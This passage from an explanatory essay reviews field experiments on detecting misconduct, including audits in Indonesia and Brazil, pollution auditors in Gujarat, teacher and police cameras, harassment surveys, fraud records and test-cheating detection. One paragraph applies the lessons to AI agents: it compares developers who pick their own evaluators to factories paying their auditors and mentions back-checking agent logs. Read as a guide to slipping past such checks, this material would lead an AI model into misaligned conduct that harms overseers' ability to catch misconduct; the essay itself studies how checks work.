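Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew auditors were coming. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were procedural. In 38% the team had not followed the purchasing rules, and in 17% there were too few receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, so although all of these villages were audited, the chance of finding evidence that could support a prosecution was low. Officials had more reason to fear embarrassment, because the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Where the village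 head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that an audit would bring the missing share down to about 6%. He did not assign election dates at random, so other differences between these villages could explain some of the reduction.

J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by a research network that runs such experiments, reports that many people considered the audit agency corrupt. The agency's findings were still informative, because villages with paperwork that auditors rated more highly also had less money missing by the engineers' measure. The auditors' scores for the road itself showed no such relationship, so an overseer who relied on how the road looked would have learned little about theft.

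### Asking villagers to watch

Olken also tested whether villagers could do some of the checking. Officials had to account for the money at three public meetings, but people in Java consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head decides whom to invite. In some villages, chosen at random and independently of the audits, Olken's team distributed 300 or 500 extra invitations. In others, it also attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation.

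Attendance rose by about 40%, and villagers returned some 140 completed forms per meeting. But the share of money missing fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Even with the forms, meetings seldom led to serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding the money back.

The invitations reduced theft from wages by 14 to 22 percentage points of labour spending. They had no effect on theft from materials spending, which made up most of the cost. Olken argues that officials often persuaded people to work for nothing and then billed the programme for their wages, so a worker who came to the meeting might recover his own money. If a road contains too little gravel, everyone loses slightly, so nobody has much reason to complain. The comment forms helped only where schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads did so, the village elite could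 steer the forms to its supporters.

*Monitoring Corruption* by Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), which shares its main title with Olken's paper, re-examines his experiment. It finds that wider participation greatly reduced missing money in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that people leave the checking to the auditors once they believe the auditors will do it properly. Splitting the sample after the results are known makes a chance finding more likely, so this is weaker evidence than Olken's main comparison. If they are right, an overseer who adds audits to a system of reporting should expect fewer useful reports.

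### Brazil's audit lottery

From 2003, a Brazilian federal agency chose municipalities for audit by public lottery, and every municipality with up to 500,000 inhabitants was eligible. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, the chance of selection was 1.3% in each lottery. Over ten lotteries, a municipality would have had about a 12% chance of being audited.

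The lottery selected some municipalities more than once, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with those receiving their first audit. According to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, their data cover 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of subsequent legal action by 20%.

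Olken's eight percentage points and Brazil's 8% are easy to confuse. If corruption would otherwise have taken 25% of a town's money, an 8% reduction would leave it at 23%, whereas a reduction of eight percentage points would leave it at 17%. The experiments also differ because Olken measured what officials do when they know an audit is coming, while the Brazilian comparison measured what remains of an audit's effect years later, when another audit is possible but unlikely.

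The Brazilian study measured corruption using the auditors' own reports, so an official who had learned from the first audit how to hide corruption better would have looked more honest in the second. Some of the 8% reduction may therefore reflect better concealment.

Avis and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. This conclusion depends on their economic model of how politicians behave, because the lottery assigned audits but not the penalties that followed. Appointed officials may have had less to fear, since Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that senior bureaucrats in audited municipalities stayed in their jobs even when auditors uncovered strong evidence of corruption.

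### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories with a high potential for pollution must send the regulator an audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, much as companies do for financial audits elsewhere, so an auditor who reports high pollution may lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors paid by the factories they inspected often underreported pollution. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one would cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors in the control group reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke and that 73% were just below it. When engineers from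 independent colleges took readings at the same places, they found that 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were just below it.

Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. An auditor could save money by writing down a figure that narrowly passed instead of measuring, so even a clean plant might get an invented reading.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

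- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came close to the engineers' earned more than those whose readings did not.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new rules, that fell to about 5%. Some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors. The new rules did not end false reporting, however. Auditors working under them still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

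The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary between plants. Most of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for factories far above the limit. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the control group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

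Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had some effect of their own. The parts also depend on one another, so an overseer who copied only the cheapest one should not expect the same result. Even if the engineers recheck an auditor's work, he still has a reason to please clients who decide whether to rehire him, and a randomly assigned auditor may invent readings if the fee doesn't cover real ones.

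### More inspections at the same factories

Over the same period, and with some of the same factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of official inspections for a random group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Compliance improved only slightly.

According to a 2014 version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the programme's extra visits more than doubled a plant's chance of being inspected and of being cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit. A department that judged itself by its inspections and citations would therefore have overestimated the programme's success.

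The regulator already knew roughly which plants polluted most. When it chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The randomly assigned inspections went mostly to plants with smaller violations, which the regulator rarely punished severely. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. They based this estimate on a model fitted to the experiment's data, because the regulator's own inspections were not randomly assigned.

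The inspection game in economic theory treats all delegates alike, so the overseer has no reason to inspect one rather than another. The regulator in Gujarat did have reason to target particular plants, and ignoring it made inspections less effective. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator still had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A regulator that relied only on its own judgement would seldom visit a plant that had always looked clean, and so would not learn if that changed. Regulators could sensibly send most inspectors where they expect trouble and use a smaller number of random visits to test those expectations.

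Random checks worked much better on the auditors than on the factories. An extra factory inspection gave the regulator information about only one plant on one day. Auditors could not tell which of their readings the engineers would repeat, so checking a fifth of them gave the auditors a reason to take every reading carefully. The regulator therefore received better information about every plant the auditors visited.

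### Callers, teachers and police officers

In the monitoring experiments, an overseer watches people as they work or continually checks their work. In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) studied an American company whose staff telephoned people to ask for donations to a nonprofit organisation. Successful calls increased the callers' pay, so they had a reason to claim pledges that nobody had made. The company checked for this by calling back some of the supposed donors.

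The company varied how much of this checking the callers could see, in an experiment that involved 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. It also kept checking calls without telling the callers, so the researchers could measure cheating even where callers thought nobody was looking. Normally, a company that cuts back on checks also loses the evidence of what happens next.

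A significant share of the callers cheated more when they thought checks had become rarer, as economic theory predicts. Many others did not change their behaviour. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, those who cheated more tended to see their employer as unfair or uncaring. The experiment did not randomly assign these opinions, so it isn't clear that treating staff better would reduce cheating. People inclined to cheat may also be inclined to think badly of their employer.

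How employers pay people can create misconduct that supervisors then have to detect. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, another experiment with fundraising callers, compared a fixed wage with pay that depended on doing better than colleagues. Competitive pay increased output but also led to considerable cheating, and some workers sabotaged each other.

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) examines a simpler kind of misconduct, the frequent absence of teachers from small informal schools in rural Rajasthan, India. The researchers gave cameras to a randomly chosen group of the 113 schools in the experiment. According to J-PAL's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural Udaipur, India*, a pupil photographed the teacher with the class at the start and end of each day, and the day counted only if the pictures were at least five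 hours apart and showed enough children. Teachers earned between 500 and 1,300 rupees a month, depending on how many days counted.

Teacher absence was 21 percentage points lower in schools with cameras than in schools without them. The researchers measured it through unannounced visits to both groups, so the result doesn't depend on the photographs. Pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations, which suggests that teachers did useful work on the extra days and didn't just turn up for the photographs. Every teacher with a camera also had the new pay scheme, so the experiment doesn't show what cameras would have done alone. J-PAL warns that government teachers, who have more political power, might successfully resist such a scheme.

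Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, randomly assigned 2,224 police officers in Washington, DC, to wear a camera or not and followed them for at least seven months. The cameras had no detectable effect on use of force, complaints, other police activities or court outcomes. The estimated effects were very small as well as statistically insignificant.

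This surprised many people because a much-cited 2012 experiment in Rialto, California, had suggested that cameras have a calming effect. Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations* quotes the Washington researchers saying people should "recalibrate" their expectations of large changes in behaviour, particularly in places like Washington.

### Why some checks changed behaviour

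The cameras in Rajasthan and Washington both made a reliable record, but people used the records very differently. In Rajasthan, a photograph showed only whether the teacher was there, and someone in the office used the photographs to work out her pay. In Washington, police video shows whatever happened in front of the officer, so somebody has to find the relevant few minutes, decide whether the officer behaved properly and then persuade others to act on it.

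The table compares this pair with three of the other experiments.

| Experiment | What the overseer learned | What followed for the delegate | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audits of Indonesian roads | Mainly faults in paperwork | A public reading of the findings, but rarely prosecution | Missing money fell by about 8 percentage points |
| Independent auditors in Gujarat | More accurate pollution readings | Severe penalties for the dirtiest plants | Pollution fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants |
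| Extra random inspections in Gujarat | Little that was new about the worst plants | More citations, but few costly penalties | Slight |
| Cameras for teachers in Rajasthan | Whether the teacher came each day | Higher or lower pay that month | Absence fell by 21 percentage points |
| Cameras for police in Washington | Whatever someone found in the video | Nothing automatic | None detected |

Checks seem to change behaviour when they give the overseer new information and that information has predictable consequences. The extra inspections in Gujarat provided little new information and did little to make the consequences predictable, while the Washington cameras provided information without a predictable consequence. This pattern fits economic theory, but with only five cases, it is easy to find a pattern once the results are known.

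Washington's result also has other possible explanations. Officers without cameras often work beside officers who have them and may behave better because of it, which would make the two groups look alike. The Association for Psychological Science's *DC Government Study Finds Body-Worn Cameras Have No Effect* mentions this possibility and adds that the data did not include unreported force. Cameras might have led officers to use less force but report a larger share of it, and the two changes would cancel out in the records. There may also have been little misconduct left for cameras to prevent.

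The Washington experiment tested whether cameras change average conduct, not whether video is useful as evidence. Brereton favoured official helmet cameras for Australian soldiers. The Washington results give little reason to think that wearing cameras would be enough to restrain a patrol, but a commander who regularly reviewed the footage would depend less on the patrol's account.

### When workers hide what they do well

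Workers who are closely watched can also hide things from an overseer. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a Chinese factory that was the world's second-largest producer of mobile phones, where managers could see across the assembly floor. He placed researchers on the lines as ordinary workers, and they learned that their colleagues had found faster or easier ways of doing some tasks. When a manager came near, the workers went back to the official method because explaining the difference was not worth the trouble.

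Bernstein then had curtains put up around some of the lines. The workers inside could still see each other, but managers could no longer watch them from across the floor. Output on those lines rose. Behind the curtains, workers could use their better methods openly, try out new ones and teach them to each other.

The workers had been acting for their managers' benefit, and they did worse work than they would have done unobserved. An overseer who sees everyone following the rules may therefore conclude that the rules work well. The experiment covered only a few lines in one factory, and the unofficial methods Bernstein studied were mostly helpful, but a curtain would also have hidden dangerous shortcuts. The factory could still count the phones each line made and test them for faults. An overseer who cannot check the results this way would take a larger risk by granting the same privacy.

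The hidden methods in this factory differ in practice from the false accounts of the Australian patrols, but both came from people who expected trouble if they were honest. If an overseer punishes every departure from procedure, workers have as much reason to hide a useful one as a harmful one. If they can report a shortcut without penalty, she has a chance to find out whether it is useful or harmful.

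### Getting workers to report harassment

The best experimental evidence on reporting comes from Boudreau and colleagues' telephone survey of 2,245 Bangladeshi garment workers, described in J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*. The researchers randomly varied how they asked about harassment by managers. Some workers answered direct questions, while others had their answers randomly altered to protect them, a method called hard garbling.

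After correcting for the altered answers, the researchers found much higher rates of complaint than under direct questions.

| Type of harassment | Direct questions | Increase with altered answers | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | about 5.9% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | about 6.7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | about 14.4% |

An employer that asked directly would have found about a quarter of the physical and sexual harassment that workers reported under the safer method. Reports of threats increased less, perhaps because workers were already less afraid to mention them.

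People have reason to fear the consequences of reporting. VoxDev, a website where economists explain their research, cites evidence that people who report violence by a co-worker suffer large losses in employment and earnings for at least five years.

Boudreau and colleagues also tested two simpler methods that an employer might prefer. In one, interviewers spent time building rapport with the worker. In the other, they did not record the worker's production team. Neither significantly increased reporting overall, though an earlier version of the study suggests that rapport may affect men and women differently. The result is discouraging for organisations that rely on friendly interviewers and promises of anonymity, which are common in staff surveys.

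Leaving out the team also prevents the employer from telling where the problem is. Using team data, Boudreau and colleagues found that harassment was widespread rather than confined to a few managers, and that victims were often the only ones in their team. Dismissing the worst offenders would therefore leave much of the harassment in place. A lone victim also has more need of the protection that altered answers provide.

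Unlike the engineers in Java, these researchers had no separate measure of how much harassment there was. They infer that the extra complaints are mostly true because workers had good reason to under-report and little reason to lie. That is plausible, and asking the same questions under both methods makes the comparison fair, but the method that drew more complaints may have made false accusations easier for some workers, as well as true ones. The survey also measured only what workers said, not whether harassment falls when an employer acts on the results. Senior managers at this company wanted to know how much harassment there was and invited the researchers in, which firms that would rather not know are unlikely to do.

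### What carries over to other settings

These effects are unlikely to be the same size in other settings. The thirty per cent fall in theft from road projects in Java gives no basis for predicting how much an audit would reduce expense fraud at a bank, where the penalties, records and people are different. Duflo and colleagues likewise warn that their results in Gujarat may not apply to other industries, or even to environmental regulation in other countries.

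Some of the reasoning applies better to other settings. In any industry, an auditor hired and paid by the party he audits has a reason to be lenient, and repeating a random sample of his work is a practical way to check whether he has been. Banks could have a second team telephone customers the first team had already contacted. Military investigators could reopen a few complaints that others had dismissed, without telling the original investigators which ones.

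The experiments on deterrence are more relevant to the people and companies responsible for AI agents than to the agents themselves. A developer that selects its own outside evaluators and controls what they can publish has some of the same influence over them as a Gujarati factory had over its auditor. OpenAI did not pay the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, but it decided which weeks they could examine. Back-checks should be easier for AI agents than for factories, because a second team can reread the same work in a stored log, while a second engineer cannot measure smoke that has already dispersed.

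Field experiments are poorly suited to studying rare disasters. With 2,224 officers and several months of data, researchers can estimate an average rate of complaints fairly well, but one catastrophic act by one officer would hardly affect it. A check's effect on the average is therefore a poor guide to whether it would prevent such an act. Most experiments are also short. The auditors in Gujarat knew the new arrangements would last two years, and it is hard to know whether they would eventually have found a way to collude with factories again.

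### Misconduct that nobody measured

Economic theory predicts that close checks on one kind of misconduct will push people towards another, and Olken found signs of this in Java. The auditors examined receipts and inspected the road, but they did not ask whom the village team had hired. In audited villages, the project head's relatives were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were eight points more likely. These differences are large, since only about 30% of households overall had someone working on the project.

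Olken considers favouritism the likelier reason that project heads who expected an audit hired relatives, but he does not claim to have proved it. A project head may instead have hired relatives because he trusted them to work hard. If so, one might expect him to favour other people with strong ties to the community too, but Olken found no significant sign of this. Officials' relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs.

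People who stole in these villages already avoided whatever was easiest to check. The accounts gave accurate prices for gravel, which anyone could find out, but overstated how much the village had bought, which nobody could see once the gravel was under the surface of the road. The invitations reduced theft from wages, and some of it may have moved to materials, mostly in audited villages, but the evidence was too weak to be sure.

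The same difficulty affects the timing of a check. Factories in Gujarat knew when their auditor would visit and could run their pollution filters just for that day. The engineers who repeated the readings arrived unannounced, which made it harder for factories to prepare. A factory could also have diluted its waste water to lower the concentration of pollutants without releasing less of them, so the researchers checked the volume of waste water and found that it had not changed.

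In each case, the researchers could look for the other kind of misconduct only because they had thought of it beforehand. Olken knew about the jobs because his survey had asked villagers whether they were related to the people in charge. If he had left out that question, the experiment would have shown the same fall in missing money and no sign that anything else had changed. Even with the answers, he could not put a value on the jobs and subtract it from the eight percentage points.

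## Fraud records and staff surveys

Olken could measure theft from village road projects independently because he could dig up the roads. Most organisations cannot do anything similar, so they depend mainly on records of discovered misconduct and on surveys, which contain only what staff noticed and were willing to report.

### How employers discover fraud

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) is probably the largest regular survey of fraud at work. It covers fraud that people commit against their own employer, such as false invoices, inflated expense claims and bribes from suppliers. In 2025 the association, a professional body for investigators, asked its certified examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. It received 2,402 usable answers from 143 countries and territories.

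Tips exposed 43% of cases. Internal audit found 15% and managers' routine reviews found 13%, while external auditors, who check the accounts on behalf of shareholders and others, found only about 2%. Tips have been the most common means of detection in every edition since 1996.

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. A hotline that only staff know about will therefore miss many people who could use it.

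Tips may come first in these figures simply because so many people are in a position to give one. The figures do not show that colleagues report a larger share of the frauds they notice than auditors recognise among those they examine. Suppose an organisation suffers 1,000 frauds. Colleagues notice all of them but report only 43, while auditors examine 20 and recognise 15. Tips then account for nearly three times as many discoveries as audits, although colleagues reported only about 4% of the frauds they noticed and auditors recognised 75% of those they examined.

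The typical case had lasted 12 months when someone discovered it. The median was six months for frauds found by surveillance, seven for automated monitoring of transactions, 12 for both tips and internal audit, 18 for external audit, and 24 when the police were the first to tell the employer. ACFE suggests that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. Some of the difference probably arises because the methods find different frauds. Software that compares payments with invoices may flag a crude double payment within weeks but never detect a bribe. If a colleague mentions the bribe three years later, it counts as a slow discovery by tip, even though more software would not have uncovered it sooner.

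The 12-month figure also excludes every fraud that is still going on, because it covers only completed investigations. If fewer than half of all frauds are ever discovered, the median fraud is never discovered, so frauds as a whole have no median time to discovery.

Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost a median of $475,000, compared with eight months and $50,000 for those by ordinary employees. Executives can override controls more easily, and the people best placed to notice their frauds are often their subordinates.

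According to the examiners, 84% of the culprits had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. However, the examiners were describing people they already believed to be guilty, and without a matching figure for honest employees, the false-alarm rate cannot be calculated.

Criminal records of workplace fraud are even less complete. Employers referred 54% of these cases to the police or prosecutors, down from 69% in the 2008 edition. Among those that did not, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. A researcher who relied on criminal records would miss nearly half of the cases that the examiners described, as well as those no examiner saw.

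The examiners also estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud, which ACFE converts into more than $5.5 trillion a year worldwide. The 5% estimate is an informed opinion about something the examiners can't observe, so it should carry much less weight than their descriptions of actual cases.

### When the company is the culprit

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied cases in which companies had allegedly misled their investors. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 and kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed suits that might be groundless, including those that courts had dismissed and those that settled for less than $3 million, which left 216. Nearly all such cases settle without an admission of wrongdoing, so these are, strictly speaking,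 alleged frauds.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to work out who first set the exposure in motion. The press sometimes called someone else the whistleblower. The researchers credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for her warnings, because the scandal was already emerging when her information came out.

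The companies themselves revealed about a third of the frauds, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152 cases, employees exposed 17%, the largest share. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 14.5%, financial analysts 14%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which is responsible for policing this kind of fraud, exposed only 7%.

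Tips in 43% of cases and employees in 17% may look like conflicting results. But employees gave only 55% of the tips in the examiners' survey, so they account for about

0.43 × 0.55 ≈ 24%

of those cases. Much of the remaining gap comes from what each study counted. The examiners recorded how an employer learned of a fraud, while Dyck and colleagues recorded how the public did. If an employee warned the audit committee and the company then announced the problem, the company could get the credit. If she secretly told a journalist, the newspaper might get it. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed such tips, which would make employees look less important than they were.

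The victim also differs. An employer losing money to a dishonest clerk wants to hear about it. When executives deceive investors, the people who would receive an internal tip may be the ones committing the fraud, so someone who wants action has to report it outside the company.

External auditors' roles in detecting thefts from companies and frauds against investors probably differ partly because the two affect accounts differently. A theft of $100,000 hardly affects a large company's accounts, so an auditor could do the job properly and miss it. Frauds against investors often involve false accounts, which auditors are supposed to examine.

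In both studies, much of the information came from people who had learned about the fraud through their ordinary work. Dyck and colleagues estimate that access to inside information raised a potential whistleblower's chance of exposing a fraud by 15 percentage points. The advantage faded when they gave more weight to the cases with the largest penalties, presumably because outsiders will spend more time investigating a huge fraud. With that weighting, journalists' share of the exposures rose to 24%. Companies can't rely on newspapers to find misconduct that is too small to make a good story.

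Auditors had inside information too, but little reason to use it. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client in the same year or shortly afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors when someone else exposed the fraud. The polluting factories in Gujarat had similar power over the auditors they paid. After the Enron scandal and a stricter auditing standard in 2002, auditors' share of fraud exposures rose from 6% to 24%. Their earlier record therefore seems to have depended as much on their incentives and duties as on what they could see.

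### Estimating how many frauds nobody found

Neither study shows what share of fraud goes undetected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that share using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look hard for old problems. Journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors were also suspicious.

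Suppose the same share of companies, p, had been committing fraud among Andersen's clients and everyone else's. Under ordinary scrutiny a fraud comes to light with probability d, and under the extra scrutiny with probability D. The rate of discovered fraud is then pd among other auditors' clients and pD among Andersen's. Dividing the first by the second removes p, which nobody knows:

pd / pD = d / D

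If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, D is 1 and the ratio is the normal detection rate. For example, if 30 frauds are found among 1,000 ordinary companies and 90 among 1,000 former Andersen clients, the ordinary companies probably also had about 90 frauds, of which people found a third.

The actual comparison covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large American companies. Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that had begun by the end of November 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003. The companies could not have foreseen Andersen's collapse when they began these frauds, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

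| What counted as misconduct | Cases discovered | Estimated normal detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor helped to reveal | 21 | 29% |
| Accounts corrected for more than clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting misconduct in SEC enforcement releases | 59 | 52% |

Combining the first two measures gives a best estimate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. Dyck and colleagues prefer these two because new auditors were more likely to discover false accounts than, for example, secret price-fixing, which could lead to a shareholder lawsuit without any error in the books.

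The calculation fails if Andersen's clients were more dishonest to begin with, an obvious suspicion after Enron. On most measures of fraud and manipulation between 1998 and 2000, they looked no worse than other companies, and on some they looked better. The exception was corrected accounts, which affected 16.4% of Andersen's clients and 13.7% of other companies, but that gap could easily be due to chance. If it was real, the estimate for corrected accounts would rise from 34% to about 40%, so most of the hidden misconduct would remain.

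Another check looked at 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded. Former Andersen clients then had about the same rate of corrected accounts and SEC cases as other companies. They still had more shareholder lawsuits, but too few to rule out chance. Overall, the results suggest that Andersen's clients were not unusually prone to fraud, and that the extra scrutiny had uncovered frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only brought forward discoveries that were coming anyway, one would expect fewer at those companies later than at other companies.

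The estimate assumes that scrutiny exposed every fraud, which it certainly did not. About a quarter of the clients that changed audit firms kept the same audit partner, who had moved with them. This error makes the estimated normal detection rate too high. If the new auditors and everyone else found only 80% of the old frauds, the normal rate was 0.8 × 33%, or about 26%. A third is therefore better read as an upper limit, provided that Andersen's clients were like the others.

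Between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large American companies in an average year were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of such companies that are caught, gives about 10% that were committing fraud, detected or not, with a range of 7% to 14%. The estimate covers only one period, and the method can't show how much expense fraud or bullying goes undetected.

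The detection rate for shareholder-lawsuit fraud was only 29% at companies with less than $750 million in assets. Lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company, so fewer look for a case.

### Traces in test answers

Some misconduct leaves evidence in data that an organisation already holds, so an overseer can find it even if no witness speaks. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating by teachers and school administrators in Chicago. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave in a standard multiple-choice test from 1993 to 2000. A teacher who wants better results can fill in or correct answers after the pupils have left. The quickest way is to change the answers to the same run of questions on many answer sheets, which leaves a block of identical answers.

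The first thing they looked for was a large rise in a class's scores that disappeared the following year. Good teaching also raises scores, but pupils should keep much of what they have learned. For each class, they ranked the gain in the current year and the same pupils' gain in the next year on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class at 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next scores about 1.8. A class with an excellent teacher might go from 0.95 to 0.50 and score 1.15. An average class scores 0.5.

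They also ranked each class on four signs of tampering in the answers themselves:

- the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance, given the pupils' past and future scores and their backgrounds
- how closely pupils' answers matched across the whole test
- whether the matching was concentrated in certain questions
- whether pupils missed easy questions and got hard ones right, compared with others who had the same total score

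Suspicious scores or answers don't prove cheating. A teacher may have spent weeks on one topic, which would make the pupils' answers alike. The method works because the two kinds of evidence rarely occur together in honest classrooms. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 classes have suspicious scores and 5% have suspicious answers. If all the classes were honest and the two signs were independent, about 25 classes would have both by chance. If 200 do, something else must explain most of the other 175. The overseer can therefore estimate how common cheating is without being sure about any single class.

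Jacob and Levitt concluded that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. To test their detection method, they randomly assigned pupils to imaginary classes, where it found little cheating. When they altered real answers themselves, it missed many moderate cases, so the true figure is probably higher. In a third test, the school system retested some classes under conditions that prevented teachers from interfering, and suspected classes lost much of their gains while the others kept theirs.

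The retest matters most because it provided new evidence that did not depend on the statistics, and it gave innocent teachers with odd results a way to clear their names. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reported that the investigation led the city to dismiss six teachers and reprimand three principals. These numbers are tiny compared with the estimated 4% of the city's classrooms. The comparison is rough, because the estimate covers several years and the city retested only some classes. It still illustrates how much easier it is to estimate misconduct than to prove who committed it.

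The pattern of cheating fits economic theory. After 1996, Chicago attached more importance to the tests, particularly for low-achieving pupils, and cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in others. Cheating was less common in classrooms where two grades took different tests at once, which would have made tampering harder.

A method like this works best before people know about it. Jacob and Levitt point out that a more careful teacher could skip some questions or change different ones for different pupils. The pupils would probably still do worse the next year, which is harder for the teacher to disguise. The data also do not show what the teacher did, because altering the sheets, giving the answers aloud or teaching from a copy of the test would produce similar results.

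### What a quiet hotline means

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) examined the records of a firm that runs hotlines for other companies. They found that companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits, so employers cannot assume that a low number of reports is good news.

One explanation is that managers who hear about a problem early can correct it before anyone sues. Another is that well-run companies both encourage people to speak and give them less reason to go to court, in which case the reports themselves may achieve little. Comparing companies can't easily separate these explanations.

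The fraud examiners' survey is similarly hard to interpret. Organisations with a formal reporting channel, such as a hotline, detected fraud after a median of 11 months and had a median loss of $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 at those without one. Hotlines may have reduced both figures, but they can also change which frauds an organisation discovers. Suppose an employer without a hotline finds two frauds, of $100,000 and $200,000, so its median loss is $150,000. If a hotline also reveals a $20,000 fraud, the median falls to $100,000, even though the hotline has not prevented or shortened any fraud.

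A quiet hotline is not always a bad sign, however, because few reports can mean either frightened staff or little misconduct.

| Invented company | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy hotline | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Frightened staff | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Little misconduct | 10 | 50% | 5 |

To tell the last two apart, an overseer can use the logic of capture and recapture, taking the incidents that audits or customer complaints revealed and checking how many of them employees had already reported. If auditors found 20 incidents that several colleagues must have noticed, and the hotline had received a report about only one, the silence is alarming. If it had received reports about ten, the low total is more reassuring.

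She should also count reports that arrive by other routes. Among the examiners' cases in which someone used a formal channel, 46% involved a web form, 34% email and 23% a telephone hotline, so a lack of calls may just mean that people prefer to report in writing. Whistleblowers who went directly to a person instead of using a formal channel most often chose their own supervisor (32%). Hotline statistics don't include those conversations unless the supervisor passes them on.

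A busy hotline doesn't prove that a company is healthy, either. Allegations at Wells Fargo rose for years before the board treated them as a serious risk. Stubben and Welch compared companies, so their result gives little guidance about a sudden jump in reports at one branch, which may well mean that something has gone wrong there.

### What happens to people who speak

Of the 152 large frauds exposed by someone other than the company's management, employees exposed 27. More than a third of these employees concealed their identity. Of those whose names became public, 82% (which implies about 14 of 17) said that their employer had dismissed them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their duties. The lawyer of James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, predicted that Bingham would never get another job in corporate America. Several employees moved to a different industry or town,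 and many said they would not blow the whistle again.

That rate comes from a few very public scandals, so we should not expect four in five people to suffer for an ordinary complaint to the personnel department. It also depends mostly on the whistleblowers' own accounts. In 29% of the cases with a named employee, there was a wrongful dismissal lawsuit, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the employer had fired the person for speaking up or the person had spoken up in revenge for being fired.

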